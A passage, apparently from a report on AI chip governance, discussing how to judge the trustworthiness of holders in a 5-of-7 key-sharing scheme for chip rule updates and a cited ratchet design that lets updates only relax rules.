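| Who can restore a backup, and a witnessed test of the process | A hidden route to the share, or a share that an accident could destroy | Allow at most two such holders in a 5-of-7 group |
| Past intrusions, lost devices and failed attacks | Weak protection | Assume a higher chance of compromise |

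Some of this evidence will never be available. An inspector can confirm that an agreement exists but can't prove that no secret one exists, and few intelligence agencies will let foreigners list their administrators. Where evidence is missing, designers should recalculate the capture number using the assumptions in the last column. If the result is 1, adding more holders of the same kind won't help, so designers should look for a different kind of holder or reduce what the key can do.

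Aarne and Petrie describe one way to reduce it, a ratchet that lets updates relax the rules but never tighten them. Five colluding governments could still free their own chips from the rules, but they couldn't use an update to shut down anyone else's. But honest holders couldn't tighten the rules either, even if AI turned out to be more dangerous than they had expected.
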